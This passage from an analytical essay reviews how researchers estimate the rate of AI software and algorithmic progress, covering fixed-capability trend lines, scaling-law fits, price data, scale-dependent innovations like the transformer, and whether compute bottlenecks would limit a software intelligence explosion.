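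In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". The analyst picks a capability level and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one had. The analyst plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The points trend downward, and the slope of the line through them is the rate of software progress.

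Two models from the Chinese Qwen family show the arithmetic. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months is

10^(12/7.5) ≈ 40x a year

The example comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. He fitted a line at each of twelve levels of the index. The median slope was 16x a year, and an average using his subjective weights was 57x, which he rounded to 60x.

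Nine of the twelve slopes lie between 2x and 26x a year, and the other three are 70x, 210x and about 30,000x. Removing the 30,000x slope would lower the weighted average from 57x to about 25x, so the median is the safer summary. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used much the same method on ten overlapping bands of capability. The rates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The researchers put this result in an appendix because they considered the method unreliable.

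### Fitting capability to compute and time

The other method uses all the models in a data set, including those that set no records. Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted standard collections of text. They took the scaling law for loss and let the effective size of models and data grow with time:

L = a / (N × e^(gt))^α + b / (D × e^(ht))^β

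Here t is the number of years since a chosen starting date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods make parameters and data more effective. The equation omits the unavoidable loss L₀, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. If two models have the same N and D but the later one has a lower loss, the equation attributes the difference to software. A computer then searches for the values of a, b, α, β, g and h that best fit the measured losses.

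Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this equation. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of 2.7x a year, which later writers usually round to 3x. The ten best versions together gave a similar central figure but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

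The main weakness is that compute and time rise together. If nearly every later model is also a bigger one, the data can't easily show which change made it better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this in two steps. It starts from a simple relation between a model's capability score S and its training compute F:

S = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, the researchers looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. The researchers then worked out b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The fall in the compute requirement is

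e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6x a year

The estimated rate of software progress depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability rises with compute and is based on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and about 20x. A lower k gives a higher rate because it attributes less of the gain in capability to compute and more to software.

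The researchers also estimated k from all models with known compute, whatever their recipe. This gave only 2.7x a year, which probably understates software progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so fitting a line without dates counts some of the software gain as an effect of compute. Fitting compute and date together in a single regression gave 20x. Much the same data can therefore give estimates from 2.7x to 20x, depending on how the analyst separates the effects of compute and software, which improved together.

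### Evidence from prices, and a best guess

Better software makes models cheaper to run, so the price of using a model is another source of evidence on software progress. In *Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5x to 10x a year. To remove the effects of competition and cheaper chips, they looked only at open models and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year for algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22x, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x.

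Raw prices per token have fallen much faster, by 9x to 900x a year depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. However, prices can fall even as training compute rises, because developers can cut running costs by training a smaller model for longer. Using 10 to 100 times as much training compute reduces inference compute by roughly a factor of 10.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the price figure agrees with the training estimates of 2.5x for images and 2.7x for language. The agreement is encouraging but limited, because both training estimates leave out recent models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, but replaces the image figure with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year.

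Comparing two OpenAI models also gives a moderate rate of software improvement, 2x to 5x a year, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI. The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho estimated the rate from this gain and the usual effect of compute on MMLU scores.

In February 2026, after reviewing most of this evidence, Ho gave a best guess of 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He suggested, jokingly, that these numbers might change from day to day. His review also includes a 3x estimate that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) got from a statistical model. The other work on software progress that Epoch AI had listed by September 2026 doesn't report a newer overall rate.

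| Source | Data | Method | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image models at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | Retraining | 1.7x | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image models on ImageNet | Statistical model | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Language models, mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3x | 2x–40x (95%) |
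| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Most capable models, with k from 12 Llama models | Statistical model | 6x | 1x–50x (across families) |
| The same | Models with known compute | Regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
| The same | Ten bands of capability | Fixed capability | 10x | 2x–400x (full range) |
| Scher, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025 | Fixed capability | 16x or 57x | 2x–200x (80%, around his overall 20x) |
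| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Prices of open models | Fixed capability, adjusted for hardware | 3.2x | 1.5x–6.8x (90%) |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Published estimates and case studies | Judgement | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

This section converts the halving-time intervals from Erdil and Besiroglu and from Ho and colleagues into annual rates. With updated data, Ho's review widens the interval for the 2024 estimate to 1.5x–64x.

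### Catching up and pushing the frontier

Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, his term for how quickly others can match an existing model at lower cost. But forecasters of human-level AI usually need to know how quickly better software helps the leading developers reach capabilities that no model has yet.

Developers catching up to a leading model have the advantage of knowing that the goal is possible, and they can use that model to write training material for their own. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. This thirtyfold gain leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability without helping anyone train a better teacher.

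The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a reason to doubt that software improves by 60x a year at the frontier. With k at 0.168, a gain of that size would raise capability by 0.69 units a year. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year from all causes, or by 0.69 after April 2024. Software alone would then account for all of the improvement, with no contribution from the growth in compute. A lower k would allow for some contribution from compute, so the argument isn't decisive.

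The catch-up rate is the right one for predicting who else will soon be able to build a given model. Scher included distilled models and synthetic data because developers who are catching up can use both.

### Weak data

Tracking a single capability level is especially sensitive to errors in estimates of undisclosed training compute, because the method selects the models with the lowest compute. A model whose compute is badly underestimated is wrongly counted as a record and skews the trend line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200x for this reason, until he corrected the figures for a couple of models.

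Starting a trend line from a very inefficient model can also make software progress look too fast. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction repeated every month, the annual improvement would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times. The comparison mostly shows that two companies needed very different amounts of compute at about the same time.

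Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of Scher's result. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16x while the weighted average fell to 44x. Shah withdrew the claim but still thought the method was unreliable because its lines range from 2x to 30,000x.

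Yet Scher and Shah made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher expected that a year later a developer could match its score with a twentieth of that compute, and Shah expected about a thirteenth. Shah added that such a forecast would overstate real catch-up progress, because newer models rely more on benchmark training and longer reasoning.

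### Benchmarks and post-training

To look for signs that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, *Rosetta Stone* compared nine benchmarks on which leading companies report results with ten on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier. The difference could be due to chance. Because the test compares only 19 benchmarks, it can rule out a very large effect better than a moderate one.

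Post-training, the work that developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text, causes a bigger problem. Ho and colleagues excluded it in 2024. Newer estimates include some of its benefits because they measure the finished model's performance, but they usually count only pre-training compute, so extra post-training compute looks like better software. Scher thinks this makes little difference because post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models he studied, though he names Grok 4 as an exception.

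Public data on post-training are too poor to give a reliable trend. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10x on difficult science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has informally put post-training progress at 3x a year. Multiplying that by 3x for pre-training gives 9x, which is close to Ho's best guess, but a guess based on this calculation would rest partly on Anthropic's figure, which the company has not explained.

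Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which none of these training estimates include. In Scher's Qwen example, the newer model took far less compute to train but more to run on the same tests, because its answers were much longer. Some of the apparent 40x gain therefore came from shifting compute from training to inference.

Software progress may also have sped up since 2023, which would explain part of the gap between older and newer estimates. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a change of pace in their data, but those data end before reasoning models appeared.

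### Laboratories with different software

The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted treats software quality as a function of the date alone, as though every laboratory had equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can bias the result in either direction. His argument is easiest to follow for data alone, ignoring model size:

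ln L = constant − β × ln D − c × t − β × ε

Here ε is a laboratory's hidden advantage over others in the same year, and c is the yearly improvement in loss from better software. The estimated growth rate of software is c/β, so an error in β causes an error in this estimate.

If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, an analyst who can't see ε will attribute some of their success to data, and so overestimate β and underestimate software progress. If laboratories with poor methods use more data to compensate, the analyst will underestimate β and overestimate software progress. Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. When he set the true growth rate at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% for a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality, and 93% for a correlation of −0.5.

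Experiments that keep the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. This suggests that the estimated growth rate could be nine times too high. The factor applies to growth in logarithms, so 3x a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation, since many other differences could explain the gap. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data, but Ho has nevertheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

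Estimating k from models within one Llama family largely avoids the problem, because those models share a training recipe. A more general solution would be an experiment that assigns methods and amounts of compute at random, but this would be expensive at the scale of current models.

A separate result is also a reason for caution about the highest rates. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. The researchers drew this boundary from earlier models and checked it against later ones. It still fitted well on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics it kept rising.

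If software cut the compute requirement tenfold every year, later models should exceed the old boundary on most tests. Some boundaries may not have moved because scores were already near the maximum. Progress may also be much faster in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, than a single overall rate implies.

This evidence supports an estimate of several-fold improvement a year, but not a much more precise one. Most central estimates are 2.5x or higher, but many rely on overlapping data and share the same weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent estimates would be.

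### Dividing the credit

Effective compute is a product, so analysts divide its growth by taking logarithms. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. If software improves by 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x, and the share of that growth due to compute is

log 5 / (log 5 + log 3) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.48) ≈ 59%

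| Software growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Compute's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 70% | 30% |
| 3x | 15x | 59% | 41% |
| 6x | 30x | 47% | 53% |
| 10x | 50x | 41% | 59% |
| 50x | 250x | 29% | 71% |

With compute growing 4.5x a year instead, its share would be 58% if software grows 3x and 40% if software grows 10x. Whichever input grows faster accounts for more than half of the progress. Ho's interval for software runs from 2x to 50x, so it is uncertain which input grows faster.

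Most of compute's contribution to growth in effective compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI reports that chips' performance per dollar has risen about 1.49x a year since 2023. At that rate, better value from chips would account for only about 15% of that growth if software improves 3x a year, and 10% if it improves 10x.

The contributions of compute and software can also be measured in units of capability. With k at 0.168, a fivefold yearly increase in compute adds 0.27 units a year, and a tenfold yearly gain from software adds 0.39. The total of 0.66 is close to the 0.69 that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found for the period after April 2024. Ho's best guess therefore fits the recent pace of the frontier, provided that k is right.

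Researchers can use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide credit between two inputs whose effects don't add up. Suppose that more compute alone would raise a score by 10 points, better software alone by 4, and both together by 20. If compute is added first, it gets 10 points and software gets the other 10. If software is added first, it gets 4 and compute gets 16. Averaging the two orders gives compute 13 points and software 7.

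According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to attribute roughly 45% of progress in image recognition to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. For language models, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of progress to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to better methods. For example, they attributed 81% of the progress between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to scale.

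These shares describe past growth and can't be used to predict what would happen if one input stopped growing. With compute growing 5x a year and software 3x, software accounts for 41% of progress. If compute stayed constant, progress would probably continue at less than 41% of its pace, because software would slow too. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that some improvements help only with more training compute.

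Software progress also causes some of the growth in compute, since investors pay for larger training runs partly because better methods have made the resulting models useful. In the Shapley example, removing better software would reduce the gain by 10 points and removing extra compute would reduce it by 16. These add up to 26, more than the 20 points gained, because part of the gain depends on having both.

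A share also applies only to the period it covers. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Compute's share of that year's improvement would be close to zero, even though developers could not have built the models without the enormous amount of compute they were already using.

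## Whether software gains depend on more compute

If training compute stopped growing, software progress could slow for two reasons. Some methods save far more compute in large models than in small ones, so their benefit stops growing when models stop growing. Researchers may also need large experiments to find new methods, including methods that help small models. To the extent that either is true, some software progress depends on hardware growth.

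### Adding up the known innovations

Work by Ho and colleagues implied that better methods made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to trace that figure to particular innovations. In tests called ablations, the researchers trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

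Most of the innovations gave only small gains. A newer activation function, the formula that sets each artificial neuron's output, gave 1.17x, and a newer way of encoding each word's position gave 1.44x. Newer schedules for adjusting the size of training steps gave less than 1.05x. The biggest gains, nearly 2x each, came from rescaling the network's internal signals at an earlier point and from replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

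The gains also didn't multiply. If they had, four of these changes would have given 3.4x together, but a model with all four older components needed only 1.33x as much compute. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. The swap would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The full change from an LSTM to a transformer gave a gain of 6.3x, measured at a loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. For innovations that were hard to test in small models, the researchers took estimates from other papers: 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 60x, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

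### How a steeper slope looks like software progress

The researchers next trained each kind of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 11 million for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM depended on scale, growing from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26x at about 3 × 10¹⁶. A modern transformer and one with 2017-style components improved at almost the same rate as they grew, so the later refinements gave about the same small gain at every size.

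On a graph with logarithmic scales, the loss above the unavoidable minimum falls along a roughly straight line as compute increases, and the transformer's line is steeper. An example with invented slopes shows what follows from this:

old method: loss = C^(−0.075)

new method: loss = C^(−0.1)

Here C is compute divided by the amount at which the two lines cross, and loss is divided by its value at that point.

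| Compute with the new method | Loss | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1x |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 10,000 | 10x |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 100 million | 100x |

The new method's gain rises tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute, even though the method itself stays the same. If developers increase compute by 4.2x a year, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses for frontier models, the gain grows by about 1.6x a year. An analyst who compared each year's best model with the old method would report steady software progress even if nobody had had a new idea since the new method appeared, because growth in C alone would raise A in the identity E = C × A.

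The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which earlier method is the baseline. The researchers calculate that, as compute grows, modern mixture-of-experts transformers become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant 2x advantage, so their rate of progress is zero.

Some estimates of software progress avoid this problem. When an analyst follows a single capability level, the new method's gain at that level is fixed (in the table, always 10x at a loss of 0.50), so growing compute can't inflate it. Nearly all the models from 2023 to 2025 in Scher's analysis were also already transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain his high rates.

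### Extending the lines to large models

To see whether scale could explain the missing factor of 350, the researchers extended their lines to the compute of frontier models. They also added a second scale-dependent change, a new way of dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most extra compute into bigger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow equally, a rule developers call Chinchilla scaling. The researchers calculated the gain from this change with a scaling law instead of measuring it. The two rules are similar at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute beyond them.

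The total depends on how much compute the new model uses, and the researchers lowered some of their figures when they revised the paper.

| Version | Compute | LSTM to transformer | Chinchilla rebalancing | Other changes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (2023) | 725x | 3.7x | 2.6x | 6,930x |
| Original | 2 × 10²³ FLOP (2025) | 846x | about 10x | about 2.5x | 21,400x |
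| Revised | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (2023) | 352x | 3.7x | about 2.6x | 3,360x |

The two scale-dependent changes make up about 90% of each total, measured in orders of magnitude. The revised paper also raises the small-scale gains from 6.3x and 26x to 7.9x and 29x. Its total still falls short of the 22,000x estimate by a factor of about 6.5, a gap that better data and many minor innovations could fill.

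*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis by the research group Forethought, uses the original paper's figures to estimate that efficiency would have risen only 155x between 2017 and 2025, instead of 21,400x, if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155x comes from the switch to transformers, so progress without it would have been slower still. The original paper mentions a gain of just 20x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but that is hard to reconcile with the 26x that the researchers measured with less compute.

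All these totals rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the approximation C ≈ 6ND, and the researchers fitted their lines to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. They therefore projected a trend from little more than one order of magnitude of compute across another five or six. In the revised paper, varying the slopes gives totals from 485x to 35,860x.

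The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because the field has spent years learning how to scale transformers and has hardly studied how to scale LSTMs. The researchers tuned the learning rate equally carefully for both designs, but they accept that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. Plain gradient descent, for example, looked much worse than Adam for training transformers until someone found settings that suited it.

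Other evidence on the slopes is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also had a steeper slope in speech recognition, but Bansal and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers and a transformer-LSTM hybrid had similar slopes in translation. The extrapolation gives a gain of 91x (77x in the revision) for the compute available in 2017, somewhat more than the 60x that Ho and colleagues attributed to the transformer. The transformer's advantage very probably grows with scale, but its size in today's largest models is much less certain, since nobody has trained an LSTM of that kind with 10²³ FLOP.

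The gain from mixture of experts may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes a constant 2x, but Forethought cites later papers that estimate the gain at 7x with 10²² FLOP and 20x with 10²⁰ FLOP. These two estimates disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it rises with compute.

These measurements cover only pre-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also works better at scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute.

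### What it takes to find a new method

A method that helps mainly in large models might still be easy to discover in small ones. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) looked at well-known innovations one by one. They call an innovation compute-dependent if it does little good, or even harm, at low compute but helps a lot at high compute.

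They used earlier papers to estimate gains of 20x to 50x for the transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture of experts, and about 5x to 7x for sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens. They classed all three as compute-dependent. Layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, and rotary encoding, which marks word order, gave gains of about 1.7x each and seemed to help at any scale.

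The team then tested some of these methods on two small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

| Method | XLab's class | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
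| The last two plus FlashAttention (faster use of the chip) | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about the same, so the experiment never reached a scale at which they clearly helped. The reported gains of 0.93x and 0.96x for the larger model may be too low, because both methods gave it a lower loss than the unmodified version, which should mean a gain above 1 by the team's own definition. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank as the model grew, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The two model sizes are too close together to show whether either trend continues.

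XLab's categories describe where a method yields gains. Sanderson and colleagues point out that researchers may well discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments. Soon afterwards, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, made a stronger claim in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. He also guessed that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. The low-end estimates above give a share of about 86%, measured in orders of magnitude and assuming the gains multiply.

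The study doesn't show that these discoveries required large experiments, and the transformer is evidence that such discoveries can be made with small ones. By the team's figures, its inventors trained their larger model with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed could perform in under seven hours. If the 6.3x gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP is right, a carefully tuned experiment could have shown the transformer's advantage in about one second on that chip.

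But researchers in 2017 didn't know which settings to use, and an experiment at a single small scale doesn't show whether a 6x gain will stay at 6x or rise into the hundreds. Comparing slopes across several small models can show which will happen, provided the lines stay straight. Researchers who test at only one small size would also discard any method that does harm at that size, as sparse attention did in XLab's smaller model.

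Josephson recounts a similar argument from Tom Davidson, who said that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though there were fewer truly frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can afford. If Josephson is right, useful experiments have to grow with the field, but they can remain much smaller than the final training run.

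### If compute growth halved

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on the need for experiments. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, and software efficiency A improves through experiments:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here C is training compute, as before, but E is the compute that developers use for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of software efficiency soon settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. If training compute grows at the same rate, g, then

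growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

where s is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. The growth rates are logarithmic, so 2x a year is half of 4x a year. Since g multiplies everything else, halving it halves the growth of time horizons.

The researchers use estimates of 0.454 for s and 0.95 for λ/β. The table applies them to compute growth of 4x or 2x a year, and adds a case in which software keeps improving at its earlier rate.

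| Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.7x | 6.8 months |
| 2x | 1.9x | 13.6 months |
| 2x, with software unaffected | 3.7x | 9.1 months |

The doubling time in the first row is close to the seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025. The other two rows show how much the results depend on the assumption that software progress slows when compute growth slows.

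That assumption comes from making experimental compute the only input to research. In this model, AI systems that did research could not speed up progress, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only acceleration. They also added human researchers, whose number grew 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

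This small correction accounts for more human researchers, but not for a sudden abundance of AI researchers. Suppose compute has two-thirds of the weight in research and labour has one-third. Suppose also that AI systems begin to multiply research labour tenfold a year just as compute growth falls from 4x to 2x. Time horizons would then grow only about 23% more slowly.

The researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute along roughly straight lines. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The comparison supports the link between effective compute and time horizons, but it doesn't test whether software progress needs experiments. Most of the time horizons were estimates from benchmark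 scores, and the lines flattened slightly at the top.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the same horizon at 80% success would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success, for example, would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

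### Whether AI researchers could manage with fixed compute

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to wait for experiments to finish. How much this would slow progress depends on how well additional research labor can replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether software gains depend on more compute from how much compute per researcher OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers should respond by buying much more of it per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of compute raises compute per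 researcher by about 2%. Plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, scarce compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which makes an explosion possible if the returns to research are high enough. They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute used in its frontier training. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, in which case a constant number of human researchers could set one off on their own. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

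The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 annual observations, and the companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption gives every company the same number of frontier experiments in every year, so the second estimate can hardly show what happens when that number changes. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues instead assumed that training used a tenth of total research and development compute, which would mean experiments used nine times as much compute as training.

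*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers the intermediate case, in which σ is 1 and more labour always helps, but with a penalty if compute stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research. AI labour then affects only the remaining third, which divides the returns parameter r by three. Their estimate of r for OpenAI since late 2022 falls from 0.95 to about 0.3, and all their other estimates fall below 1. On their figures for OpenAI, software would have to improve more than 30x a year to raise the reduced value to 1.

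Software progress could still accelerate greatly before a compute bottleneck limited it. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with the formula from his takeoff model, setting ρ at −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, enough to fit a year of progress into twelve days. The limit was only fourfold in the earlier example with ρ at −0.5, so how much the bottleneck matters depends heavily on modest changes in ρ, which nobody has measured well.

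Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* gives a different reply. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can do more of both. If efficiency doubles, the amount of AI labour and the number of experiments of a given quality both double, so neither limits the other. But the same improvement lets developers train a better frontier model on the same chips. If experiments have to be scaled up to match that model, as Whitfill and Wu note, the same chips can still run only as many as before.

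Forethought argues that scale-dependent gains affect this dispute in two ways. If past progress relied on growing compute, progress with fixed compute should be slower than the historical rate suggests. But different methods may become worthwhile at each new scale, so past progress may be a weaker guide to future progress. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, many methods might work that don't work at 10²⁷.

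Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the best way to make progress on these questions. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software innovation the researchers achieve. They also want systematic tests of whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. One reader doubted that this would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing the real tasks involved. Ho and Whitfill point out that a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

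## Whether software gains come from algorithms or data

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. His example was Qwen3, a family of Chinese models with nearly the same network design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributed almost entirely to its data. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it written by other models and close to what benchmarks test. Millidge compared this to coaching a child for one particular exam. Llama 2 probably knows more about subjects that benchmarks don't cover, such as obscure old forum posts.

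Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this the best argument he knows for the importance of data. He adds that Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending shows that developers expect data to help, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

Ho also doubts that algorithms have changed enough to explain the measured rates. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs are not that different. He thinks better data probably explain much of the gap. He isn't sure this explanation fits the numbers, though, because some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

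Millidge admitted that he was arguing mainly from experience. As a test, he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same amount of compute.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

A 2026 experiment did almost exactly this, with seven model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the network's design, the optimizer and the training schedule. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest pair was the recipe for the fully open model OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb, a much larger dataset whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful pages.

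The experimenters used five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best balance of model size and data at each. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because the models were trained on different text and their losses on it couldn't be compared fairly. They measured a gain by finding the smallest budget at which a newer combination matched the score of the 2019 pair.

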